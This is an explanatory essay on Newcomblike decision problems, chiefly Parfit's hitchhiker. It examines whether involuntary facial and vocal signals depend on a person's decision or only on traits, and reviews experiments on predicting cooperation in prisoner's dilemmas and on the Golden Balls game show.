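# Involuntary Emotional Signals and the Choice of Counterfactuals in Decision Theory

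## The hitchhiker, the predictor and the question

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among possible acts, given its beliefs and aims. In most choices, the rest of the world reacts only to the act itself. In a small family of puzzles called Newcomblike problems, somebody may react earlier, to a forecast of the act. The forecast may come from a detailed model of how the agent reasons, or from affect, meaning a felt emotional state together with its involuntary signs, such as a blush, a facial movement or a change of voice. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should treat such forecasts, and the disagreement changes when the forecaster has seen only the agent's face.

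### The driver in the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a lift home. He cannot pay on the spot, so he promises to pay on arrival. But he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him than keeping the money, so he knows he would break the promise. The stranger can tell he is lying, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

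Parfit argues that the stranded man cannot simply decide, there and then, to keep his promise so that he will get home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the man can make the decision, he must have stopped believing that he is never self-denying, and Parfit also assumes that he would hold this new belief only if it were true. The man is therefore given away by his self-forecast, which is his expectation, at the time somebody observes him, of what he will later do.

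Parfit used the case to examine a theory of self-interest. The driver is harmed by his disposition, not by anything he does, and Parfit concludes that on this theory it would be rational for him to make himself trustworthy if he could. Keeping the promise afterwards, when doing so would be worse for him, would still count as irrational.

Later writers asked whether the traveller should pay. In Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), the stranded traveller is running out of water and will soon die. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies microexpressions, which are brief, involuntary facial movements. Both men are perfectly selfish. Ekman asks for $100 from a cash machine when they reach town. The traveller agrees, knowing that he will have no motive to pay once they arrive. Ekman sees that he is lying and drives off. In *Functional Decision Theory*,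 Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the payment at $1,000, treat death as equivalent to losing $1,000,000, and have the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy. They ask what the agent should do if she reaches the city, where the driver cannot enforce the promise.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Newcomb's problem, the best known of the family, does not involve reading a face. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. In the usual version, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor with an excellent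 record forecasts the choice, prepares the closed box and leaves. She puts $1,000,000 in it if she expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expects the agent to take both.

Defenders of taking one box point out that almost everyone who did so left with a million, while almost everyone who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers start from the fact that the contents can no longer change. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, adds an imaginary friend who knows what is in the closed box and has agreed to signal which choice is better. She will signal for both boxes whether the closed box is empty or full, so the agent can follow her advice without looking at the signal. A two-boxer can also point out that business-class passengers are richer than those in economy, even though flying business class doesn't make anyone rich, and that the same is true of one-boxers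 and taking one box.

The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. The article also cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

The smoking lesion has similar payoffs. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Among people without the lesion, the rate is 1%. Smoking does not cause cancer in the story, and the agent cannot find out whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The story has a real precedent. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, tobacco companies suggested in the 1950s that a genetic disposition produced both the desire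 to smoke and the disease. Because smoking really does cause cancer, Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, prefers a variant in which a gene causes both gum chewing and throat abscesses.

In each problem, something the agent's act cannot affect has already settled whether she gets the million, and she chooses only whether to take another thousand. Yudkowsky reports that most two-boxers therefore see no real difference between the problems. He separates them by asking whether the agent would bind herself in advance if she could. Even someone who cares only about the effects of her acts would bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes the forecast, because the binding would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would have no reason to bind herself to give up gum or cigarettes, because doing so would not change whether she has the gene or the lesion. The test shows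 that a predictor responds to something about the agent that a lesion does not, though it does not prove that an agent who never bound herself should leave the thousand behind.

### What the chooser imagines

A person weighing a choice asks, for each option, what would happen if she took it. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, write the answer as "If I were to do a, then c would happen" and call it a counterfactual. The word can also mean the whole situation she imagines for an option, including what would change and what would stay the same if she took it.

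When we imagine acting differently, it is hard to know what else to change and what to hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it. He varies the studying but holds the result fixed, although the result depends on the studying. The opposite error is to change something that the act would not change. People who see a therapist are more often anxious than people who do not, but cancelling an appointment would not make someone calm.

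Ordinary English does not settle the matter. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man, obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. It sounds true that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Here getting up earlier implies an earlier bedtime the night before, even though it does not cause it.

In all three puzzles, the choice depends on what else the agent should imagine changing along with her action. When she imagines taking both boxes, should she imagine that the closed one is empty? When she imagines smoking, should she imagine that she has the lesion? When the hitchhiker, safe in town, imagines keeping his money, should he imagine that his face in the desert would have looked different and that the driver would have left him there? The answers differ across three theories of choice.

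Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had performed. For each act, she supposes she has learned that she performed it, and she revises the probability of everything that this news bears on. She takes one box, because learning that she had done so would make it almost certain that the million is there. Under the standard form of EDT she also refrains from smoking, because learning that she smokes would be bad news about her arteries. Some refinements of EDT lead her to smoke and to take both boxes.

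Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. When she imagines the alternatives, she holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence, so she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a causal decision theorist may grant that it would be rational, before the predictor makes her forecast, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational. Parfit makes the same distinction about the self-interested driver, who has good reason to become trustworthy but no good reason to pay.

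Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that would be best, letting everything that depends on that output vary with it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither causes the other's answer. They call two things subjunctively dependent when both depend on the output of the same computation, whether or not either causes the other. When the agent imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that the predictor foresaw it and left the closed box empty, so she takes one box. A lesion computes nothing about her choice, so she imagines the same risk of cancer whether or not she smokes, and she chooses to smoke.

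In the hitchhiker's case, Yudkowsky and Soares expect agents who follow CDT or EDT to refuse to pay once they reach the city. For the CDT agent, paying would have no good effects at that point, and for the EDT agent, who already knows she is safe, it would bring no good news. A driver who can foresee this leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent pays, reasoning that the driver's earlier response depended on what her decision procedure would conclude in town. This reasoning treats the driver as the same kind of predictor as the one in Newcomb's problem.

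### Reading a mind and reading a face

Nozick opens his paper by describing a predictor that has often been right and, so far as the agent knows, never wrong, without specifying the predictor's method. Later versions are more specific. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a demon has scanned the agent's brain the night before. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor bases her forecast on a representation she builds of the agent, which might be a mental model, a set of notes or a computer simulation. A modelling predictor is one who represents or simulates the agent's reasoning and reads the choice off that representation.

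In the desert, Ekman can see the hitchhiker's face. An affect reader is a predictor who sees only the involuntary signs and has no model of the agent's reasoning. He could be as accurate as a predictor who does have such a model. Either could be right 99% of the time, one by working through the agent's deliberation step by step and the other by noticing a movement at the corner of the mouth that tends to go with broken promises.

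Detecting lies amounts to predicting payment only when the traveller correctly predicts his own behaviour, because lying depends on what the speaker believes. A traveller who sincerely expects to pay but changes his mind at the cash machine did not lie in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares first give their driver a talent for detecting lies, but later say she helps only if she predicts that the agent will pay. They use the later description to declare the case equivalent to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

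*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a wiki entry by Academian and Heighn, links the traveller's decision in town to what Ekman sees in his face. While the traveller talks to Ekman, he runs a model of his own future decision procedure to predict what he will do in town. If he is going to pay, the model "pays" too, so he can truthfully say yes, and Ekman can see in his face that he means it. The model of the decision is therefore in the traveller's head, and Ekman sees only its outward signs. This account holds as long as the traveller knows himself well and his face shows what he expects to do rather than, say, his temperament or his fear of dying.

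In an older example, which Yudkowsky retells from Gibbard and Harper, King Solomon wishes to send for another man's wife. He knows that uncharismatic rulers often do such things and frequently lose their thrones. Their "sneaky and ignoble bearing" causes the revolts, not the deed itself. Solomon's subjects are affect readers of a sort, since they respond to his bearing, which goes along with his choices. But his bearing comes from a lasting trait, much as the cancer comes from the lesion, and leaving the woman alone would not improve it. An affect reader may therefore resemble either Newcomb's predictor or the lesion, and the accuracy of his guesses is not enough to tell which.

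The remaining question has two parts. The first is whether an affect reader learns anything about the decision itself, or only about the sort of person making it. This is partly an empirical matter, because real faces and voices may reveal far less than Parfit's blush. The second is whether an agent who accepts that the reader has learned something should also let the reader's response vary across the alternatives she imagines. Accepting that the reader has learned something does not commit her to this. A causal decision theorist, for example, can agree that Newcomb's predictor is almost always right and still imagine the same contents in the closed box whichever way she chooses.

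A change in the alternatives the agent imagines also need not change what she does. She may imagine that her rescuer would have been slightly less likely to help if she had been going to refuse payment, but the improvement in her chances may still be worth less than the money. Parfit's stranded driver faces one night in the desert and has promised a great reward, whereas Yudkowsky's traveller could die and would owe only $100. A link between face and decision that is too weak to justify payment in the first case could be strong enough in the second.

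## What an involuntary expression depends on

### From the decision to the driver's response

The hitchhiker decides whether to pay when he reaches the cash machine, after the driver has looked at his face in the desert, so his decision cannot have caused the expression. If the two are connected, something already true of him in the desert must have shaped both.

According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), a paper that represents decision problems as diagrams, an accurate prediction depends on the agent's decision rule (what the agent would do after each possible observation), not on the decision itself. This avoids a circle in which the decision settles the prediction and the prediction settles the decision. Such circles are easy to create by accident. Suppose that both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and that the predictor fills the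 second box if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box. An agent who takes both boxes when the second is full, and only the second when it is empty, will always prove the predictor wrong, so assuming that she is accurate leads to a contradiction. The contradiction disappears if she predicts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

The driver is in a similar position. He wants to know what the traveller would do if he were safe in town. That question can have an answer even for a traveller the driver leaves behind, who never reaches a cash machine.

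The steps from there run forward in time, and any of them can fail. The traveller has some tendency to decide one way or the other in town. In the desert he forms a self-forecast, which causes a feeling, perhaps relief that he can promise honestly or unease at having to lie. The feeling produces an expression, and the driver responds to what he sees.

The self-forecast fails when the traveller does not know what he will do. He may be too thirsty and frightened to have thought about it, or he may meet a new argument against paying once he is in town. His choice may also be driven by something he cannot detect by introspection. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* describes an imaginary clinical trial, Newcomb's Soda, in which each subject drinks a soda that causes a strong but unconscious desire for either chocolate or vanilla ice cream. The subjects can learn which flavour they desire only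 by seeing which one they pick. A traveller with a hidden desire like this would leave it out of his forecast.

A correct forecast may not produce the expected feeling. Parfit's traveller always gives himself away when he lies, but another man might make a false promise calmly. An honest traveller might look guilty because he is terrified of dying or of not being believed. Even when someone has the expected feeling, it may not show, because people differ in how readily they blush.

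The driver may also miss the expression or misread it. Parfit sets his story at midnight, when a blush would be hard to see, though the driver could still hear a change of voice. Even a driver who reads the face correctly may not act on it. Yudkowsky's selfish driver spends $20 on food and petrol to earn a reward of $100, so he cares a good deal whether the traveller will pay. But a driver who was going to town anyway and wanted company might take the traveller whatever his face showed.

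If this chain is the only connection between the decision and the response, the response can carry no more information about the decision than the weakest link does. But a driver who watches faces could be right about most travellers even if the first link were broken, because facial expressions can correlate with choices for other reasons.

### Four sources of a telling expression

Suppose a driver has learned from experience that travellers who look at ease usually pay, and that uneasy ones usually don't.

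The traveller's ease may come from predicting his own decision. One traveller has thought about the cash machine, knows that he will pay, and relaxes because he can say so truthfully. If he had been going to keep the money, he would have expected to keep it, and the promise would have made him uncomfortable. His expression would then have been different, or at least more likely to be different. A signal with this property is decision-dependent, and how strongly it depends on the decision varies with how well the traveller knows himself.

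The expression may instead come from a lasting temperament. Another traveller is placid and warm, and people like him tend to look at ease with strangers and to pay what they owe. If he kept the money on this occasion, he would still have been placid and warm in the desert, and the driver would have seen the same open face. His expression is a trait-dependent signal, meaning that it is correlated with the decision only because a lasting trait influences both.

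To find out whether his face depends on his decision, we have to keep his temperament fixed. Someone might object that he would have kept the money only if he had been a colder man, in which case he would have looked colder too. This is like saying that a man who needs eight hours' sleep would have gone to bed earlier if he had got up at six. The objection may be true, but it changes the decision by changing his temperament.

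Yudkowsky's figures for an imaginary chewing-gum gene show how to do this. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of throat abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum seems deadly only when the two groups are combined, because most of the chewers have the gene. Similarly, one could sort travellers by temperament and compare the faces of payers and refusers within each group. If no difference remained, temperament would screen off the decision from the face, which means that once we knew a traveller's temperament, we would learn nothing more about how he had looked from his decision.

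A person's expression may also depend on how he reasons, whatever he concludes. Yudkowsky suggests that some people may blush more readily than others because of how they reason. Suppose two travellers will both pay. One thinks a promise settles the question and answers at once. The other weighs the costs and benefits while the driver waits, and his eyes wander. The driver takes the pause for dishonesty and leaves him there. The man would have looked much the same if he had decided not to pay. He could have made the same decision with a different expression only if he could have reached it by reasoning differently. Nozick's original predictor also responds to how the agent decides, since she leaves the closed box empty if she expects him to toss a coin.

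Finally, a traveller may be sincere but mistaken. He believes in the desert that he will pay, but at the cash machine he cannot bear to part with the money. If he had paid, he would have held the same belief in the desert and looked the same. His expression depends on his expectation, which did not depend on what he would actually do.

This traveller and the one who knows he will pay have the same belief, feel the same relief and show the same expression. They differ only in whether the belief would have changed with the decision. Even a driver who read faces perfectly could not see that difference, and would need to know something about how each man came to hold his belief.

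The model in *Translucent Players* (2016) can represent this difference. Its players believe that others may notice if they switch from their intended strategy to another. Standard game theory assumes that a player's beliefs about what the others are doing stay the same whichever strategy he switches to. The paper instead gives him a separate set of beliefs for each pair of intended and actual strategies. In one example, a player believes that his opponent would detect a switch with probability α and would change her own strategy if she did. For the hitchhiker, the intended strategy is to pay and the switch is to keep the money. If he changes his mind at the cash machine, the driver had no switch to detect in the desert, so α is zero. If he was already planning to break his promise when he made it, α may be high, even though he does the same thing in town.

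A real expression may depend on all four sources at once. A nervous man who expects to pay may look less trustworthy than a relaxed man who doesn't, and the driver sees only the resulting expression.

It is therefore reasonable to ask how a predictor works before deciding how to treat her. Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that the standard arguments on both sides of Newcomb's problem are incomplete, and that considering how the predictor makes the prediction yields a more complete argument. He concludes in favour of a form of causal decision theory, so considering the predictor's method does not commit anyone to taking one box.

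### Leaked information in everyday dealings

Soares (2014) argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that most choices involving other people are Newcomblike, and that perfect predictors only make such problems easy to see. People form impressions of strangers almost instantly, sometimes before they speak. They read microexpressions, posture and the rhythm of a voice, which the other person doesn't normally control. People with simple routines are also easy to predict. His examples include job interviews and a motorist who asks for shelter at a farmhouse after a breakdown on a rainy night.

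Soares calls a problem Newcomblike when knowledge of the agent's coming decision leaks into the environment. The knowledge may be imperfect, but it must correlate with her eventual action such that she would have leaked different information if she had been going to act differently. He adds that many leaks do not affect anybody's payoffs enough to matter.

One reader objected that correlation was far too general a standard. Smoking correlates with cancer in the lesion problem, which differs from Newcomb's problem in how the information gets out. On this view, Soares would have to show that the signals would change if the person's disposition changed, not just that the two are correlated.

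Taken as a definition, Soares's condition answers the objection. The smoker's arteries would have been the same even if she had been going to refrain, so the lesion leaks nothing about her decision in his sense. But elsewhere in the essay, Soares writes that a correlation with the truth is enough to create problems for causal decision theory, and most of his examples establish only a correlation. A first impression formed from a photograph could easily reflect the person's temperament, but it is hard to see how it could reflect a decision the person had not yet begun to consider.

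Some of Soares's other examples involve predictors who don't need to see an involuntary expression such as a blush. When he worked at Google and needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, he met each of them separately and adjusted his pitch to what he thought would appeal to them, based on his model of how they made decisions.

Soares's closest example to the hitchhiker is a pair of acquaintances who, he says, cannot keep a job and blame bad luck. Neither can appear reliable while behaving unreliably, and Soares thinks both would benefit from "actually becoming trustworthy". This may well be good advice, but following it would require a lasting change of character. Somebody who spent years becoming more reliable might come to look more reliable, even if no single decision to turn up on time would have changed his face. The objection concerns what would happen if the disposition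 changed, whereas Soares's own condition concerns what would happen if the act changed, so his acquaintances might satisfy the first requirement and fail the second.

If leaks of the right kind do exist, even slight ones could matter. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) examines games in which each player assigns only a small probability to others noticing a change of strategy. Players who are all rational, and believe each other to be rational, can then choose some strategies that the standard analysis rules out. The result depends on what players believe would happen if they switched, and the framework does not restrict those beliefs. It cannot be used to determine whether a real player's opponents would notice.

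### Action-determined and decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky sorts decision problems by which facts about the agent affect the outcome. A problem is action-determined if the only such facts are actions she has already taken. It is decision-determined if the outcome may also depend on what sort of choice she makes, including a choice she has not made yet, but not on her genes, her age or her method of reaching the choice. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but some decision-determined problems are not action-determined.

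The usual version of Newcomb's problem is decision-determined. The agent's choice matters twice, when the predictor prepares the closed box and when the agent takes one box or two. The problem can involve chance and still be decision-determined. If the predictor puts the million in the box with 90% probability for anyone who will take only that box, one-boxers do not all receive the same amount, but their choice is still the only thing about them that matters. Nozick's own version is not decision-determined, because his predictor penalises people who decide by tossing a coin.

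Yudkowsky draws these distinctions to determine when poor results count against an agent's way of choosing. Poor results don't discredit a person's reasoning if a predictor punishes people simply for reasoning that way. But if the outcome depends only on the choice, he argues, the agent cannot blame the predictor's bias, because anyone who chose differently, for any reason, would have done better.

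He applies the definitions to the mechanism that produces the outcomes, because a record of past cases can mislead. In one example, vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week. Vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and those with another ill for only a day. By coincidence, everyone who has tried B so far had the first genotype. In the record, everyone who chose A was ill for a week and everyone who chose B was ill for a month, so the outcome seems to depend only on the choice. A person with the second genotype who knew the facts would be foolish to choose A because of that record.

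A driver's experience with travellers could mislead him in the same way. Even if every open-faced traveller he met paid and every shifty-looking one refused, he might not know whether their faces depended on their decisions or only on their temperaments.

The hitchhiker's problem is not action-determined, since the driver responds to the traveller's face before the traveller has either paid or refused to pay. A driver who looked up the traveller's reputation would instead be responding to his past actions. The problem is not decision-determined either because, as Yudkowsky points out, some people may blush more readily because of how they reason, and others may wrongly believe that they are trustworthy. He calls the real case "decision-contaminated" because the decision is one of several influences on the outcome. Of the four sources, only the self-forecast lets the decision influence the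 outcome. The other three reflect a trait, a method or a belief that may be unrelated to what the traveller eventually does.

Yudkowsky holds that even a faint influence of this kind takes a problem out of the action-determined class. He assumes that real people exert such an influence and refers the reader to Ekman's work for the details. But he claims only that we partly betray the decisions "we know we will make", so his claim covers only people who correctly predict their own decisions.

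An affect reader also fits these definitions awkwardly because it may detect an intention that the agent later abandons. Yudkowsky defines the agent's decision as what she ends up doing, not any resolution she makes along the way. His example is a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through the petrol station on the corner. The rabbi held that this was acceptable so long as he intended to buy petrol when he turned in and changed his mind afterwards. Newcomb's predictor would not be misled, because she forecasts where the car will go. An affect reader watching the rabbi's face as he turned in might detect a sincere desire to buy petrol.

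A face can also reveal how somebody would behave in situations that will never arise. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again chooses between a closed box and both boxes, but the closed box contains a million only if the demon believes the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. People disposed to take one box in the original do worse in this version. Schwarz sees no reason to call it less fair than the original. Yudkowsky's definition distinguishes the two because it admits only decisions that the agent faces in the problem, and the agent in Newcomb's Revenge never faces the original choice.

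Many judgements of character resemble the demon's. A driver might leave a traveller behind because he looks like someone who would cheat at cards. The driver may be right about that, but the traveller's choice at the cash machine doesn't involve cards.

### Binding oneself before the observation

Yudkowsky's precommitment test, which distinguished the predictor case from the lesion case, also applies to facial expressions. For the hitchhiker, the test is whether he would look different if he had bound himself to pay before the driver saw him. Yudkowsky and Soares cite earlier work by the philosopher Simon Burgess in support of the test.

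Yudkowsky imagines that people have developed the ability to make resolutions that they then carry out automatically, with no chance to reconsider, perhaps to help them keep to diets. Suppose the traveller has this ability and, as the headlights approach, resolves to pay. If his face depends on what he expects to do, it changes, because he now knows that he will pay. If he had already sincerely but wrongly expected to pay, however, he already looked honest, and the resolution makes his belief true without changing his face. If he looks shifty by temperament, he will pay and still look shifty.

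The test gives the right answer in each of these cases, but it can go wrong when the face reflects how someone reasons rather than what he decides. A traveller who has bound himself has nothing left to calculate, so the wandering eyes and the long pause disappear. A traveller who still had to calculate would show both whichever way the calculation came out, yet under the test they would count as signs of his decision.

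The soda trial applies the test to a cause more recent than temperament. Half the subjects are randomly given the Chocolate Soda and half the Vanilla Soda. Those who drink the Chocolate Soda later receive a million dollars, whatever they eat. Anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives an extra thousand dollars. Of the earlier subjects who chose chocolate ice cream, 90% had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda. At the moment of choosing, an agent who follows standard evidential decision theory eats chocolate, because doing so is evidence that she drank the Chocolate Soda. Before drinking, she would rather bind herself to vanilla, since a choice made then is not evidence about which soda she will get. Yudkowsky put this problem and Newcomb's to four friends. All four chose vanilla, and three of them also took one box, though he acknowledges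 that the sample is small.

Binding oneself to vanilla does not change which soda one drank, so the test correctly groups the soda with the lesion. Suppose something the traveller drank that afternoon relaxes his face in the desert and makes him generous in town. His relaxed face would then be evidence that he will pay, but resolving to pay would not have made him drink it.

The test is harder to interpret for a traveller who has not bound himself. The resolution is a new event that happens before the driver looks, and it may by itself calm the traveller. A sedative might calm him too, but its effect would not show that his decision in town had been affecting his expression all along.

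Schwarz has a further reason for doubt. In his account, someone who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. He is willing to grant that an ideally rational agent would bind herself to take one box, but he denies that anyone can rationally decide to take one box. If he is right, comparing a bound traveller with an unbound one means comparing someone who will make no decision in town with someone who will.

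Yudkowsky replies that the time of the decision should not matter if it makes no difference to what the agent receives. Newcomb's predictor foresees an undecided person's choice as easily as that of someone who has bound himself, so both fare equally well if they take one box. But this is a stipulation about the predictor, and it may not hold for somebody who reads faces. A traveller who has made up his mind has a settled expectation of what he will do, which his face can reveal. If he is undecided, he may have no such expectation, or one that changes from minute to minute, and the driver may see hesitation in his face even though he would have paid. In that case, he would do better to decide early.

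A game that Yudkowsky takes from the philosopher Edward McClennen raises a similar difficulty. The second player always does better by choosing a selfish option. The first player foresees this and protects himself, so each ends up with 2. If the second player bound himself to the other option, they could get 4 and 3, but only if the first player knew. Yudkowsky notes that a purely mental resolution might not reassure the first player. The hitchhiker's resolution is also mental, so his face has to reassure the driver.

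The test therefore bears on the later part of the chain, from forecast to face. Binding fixes the decision and the self-forecast together. If the traveller's face then changes, either the forecast changed it or the act of binding affected it in some other way. The test doesn't show whether an ordinary decision would have affected the forecast. To apply the result to an unbound traveller, we have to assume that he can foresee his free choice about as well as he could foresee what he had bound himself to do. That may be true of a man who has paid many such debts, but it probably isn't true of someone who has never been in this position and has never been so frightened.

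Even a positive result would not settle whether the traveller should pay. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers someone a fortune for intending, at midnight, to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day. She keeps the money whether or not she drinks it. In Burgess's view, both problems show that a person can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. In one respect, the desert case is more like the toxin puzzle than Newcomb's problem, because an affect reader can reward only the intention that shows at the time. The traveller has a strong reason to intend to pay while the driver is looking at him, but a causal decision theorist will say that he no longer has that reason once he is in town.

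### Control of expression

Yudkowsky also considers a traveller with total control of his body language. This traveller could choose every smile and tone of voice for its effect on the driver, just as he chooses his words. His face would not reveal anything about his future decision against his will, and he could easily use causal decision theory to choose his expression.

Complete control over his expression would do a traveller little good. One who meant to cheat could smile just like one who meant to pay, so a sensible driver would give little weight to either smile. An honest traveller would be especially badly off, because he could not show that he wasn't using this skill. Parfit's traveller has a face that always betrays his lies, which would be a great advantage if he were trustworthy.

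Real people fall somewhere in between. Soares gives poker and Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as examples of settings where players struggle to control signals that people usually cannot. A driver who met an experienced player should give less weight to his smile and more to signals that are harder to control, such as the colour of his face or the pitch of his voice. Even these might mislead the driver. A speaker's voice could be steady because of past practice, whatever he intends this time. Soares also notes that con men often seem trustworthy and that honest, shy people may not.

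An involuntary expression is useful to the driver only if the traveller cannot choose the belief behind it. A traveller who cannot control his face might still gain by controlling his beliefs. If he could make himself believe that he would pay, and then keep the money when he arrived, his expression in the desert would be involuntary and sincere. Yudkowsky observes that a traveller might wish for a mind that worked like this. But if people could acquire one at will, a wise driver would stop relying on their beliefs about their future actions and look for another way to predict those actions.

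## How well faces and voices predict later choices

Suppose a driver has given many travellers lifts, and 70% of those who later paid had looked at ease in the desert, compared with 50% of those who refused. The raw gap is the difference in the probability of a favourable signal between people who choose one way and people who choose the other, which here is 20 percentage points. The decision gap is the part of the raw gap that remains when we hold everything except the decision fixed.

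The raw gap between payers and refusers can be large even when the decision gap is zero. If placid travellers look at ease 80% of the time and nervous ones 40% of the time, whether or not they are going to pay, and three quarters of payers are placid while three quarters of refusers are nervous, then 70% of payers and 50% of refusers will look at ease. A traveller's look therefore helps the driver judge whom to trust, even though no traveller would have looked any different if he had been going to decide differently.

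### Strangers before a prisoner's dilemma

In a 1993 experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, strangers who had talked for half an hour predicted more accurately than chance whether the others would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Frank, an economist, had argued that emotions such as sympathy make people cooperate and show in ways that are hard to fake. The 99 participants talked in groups of three, and each then played the game with both of the others, choosing once in each game whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection $1 each, while someone who defected against a cooperator earned $3 and left the cooperator with nothing. Each player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the other did. The players knew during the conversation that the game was coming. They could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced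 the promise, so a player who meant to defect had a good reason to look honest, as the hitchhiker does.

*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar studies with students. It measures accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicted cooperation from someone who later cooperated, divided by the odds that he predicted it from someone who later defected. A ratio of 1 means the predictions carry no information. In the first study, 60 students talked for 25 minutes in groups of three or four, and the ratio was 0.90, no better than chance. The second study followed the 1993 design more closely, with 84 students in groups of three, and the ratio was 2.19. In the third, with 158 students, the experimenters revealed the players' choices, and the ratio was 4.00.

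Sparks and colleagues then pooled their results with those of the 1993 experiment and two other studies, one by Brosig and one by Reed and colleagues. The combined odds ratio was also 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). If players expect cooperation from 60% of the people who will defect, this ratio implies that they expect it from about 77% of those who will cooperate. The results varied between studies more than chance would explain, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular setting.

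These experiments do not show how much of the gap comes from the decision, since a warm person may both look friendly and cooperate. The players could also hear each other. Sparks and colleagues left out players who had announced that they would defect, because their partners always predicted this correctly, but other talk about the game remained in the data.

The players may also have based their predictions on information that had little to do with faces. *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, attributes the predictability of choices in the prisoner's dilemma to conditional cooperation, meaning that many people cooperate if they expect the other player to. If two such people had just had a friendly talk and agreed to cooperate, each could predict the other's choice from how the conversation went. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, players predicted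 choices better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators.

How well players predict each other's choices depends on whether they know about the game while they are talking. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students talk for ten minutes in groups of three strangers of the same sex. The students learned only afterwards that they would play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They cooperated in 66% of their decisions. They correctly guessed how the others had played towards them 109 times out of 206, and chance would have produced about 108 correct guesses.

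Seventy other people watched the conversations on video without knowing that a game would follow. They guessed 228 of 409 decisions correctly, compared with about 210 expected by chance, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Another 35 viewers knew in advance what they would have to predict and did no better than chance.

The students had not heard of the game when they talked, so their faces might have shown their temperament but not a forecast of their own choices. If people can read decisions in faces only through such forecasts, observers should do better when players know about the game, and the contrast with the 1993 experiment fits this. But the experiments that announced the game beforehand often allowed longer conversations and let players make promises, either of which could explain the difference.

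At least one experiment with an unannounced game has succeeded. Manson and colleagues describe a study by DeSteno and colleagues in which strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices more accurately than strangers who had chatted online. If that result is reliable, people can learn something relevant from a person's face before that person has any decision in mind, so they are presumably learning about the person rather than about a decision.

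Over 90% of the students in Manson and colleagues' study made the same choice towards both partners. Their choices may have come mostly from lasting traits, though students who decided once how to play and applied that decision twice would produce the same pattern. If traits did determine most of the choices, the other students were poor at reading those traits. With their own choices held constant, students were more likely to expect cooperation from partners who scored higher for callousness and manipulativeness. Manson and colleagues suggest that such people present themselves charmingly.

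In 87% of cases, the students also expected a partner to make the same choice, to cooperate or defect, that they had made with that partner. They had chosen before guessing, so they may have been justifying what they had done.

### Promises on a television game show

The British television programme *Golden Balls* ended with a game in which two contestants talked briefly and then each secretly chose to split or steal a prize. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2023) covers 430 contestants, who played for an average of about £13,400. Nearly all said beforehand that they would split, but 46% stole.

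Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed 20 of these conversations to each of 456 people and asked how likely each contestant was to steal. If any estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of stealing, the viewers were right 54.1% of the time. Predicting that every contestant would split would have been right about as often, since 54% of them did.

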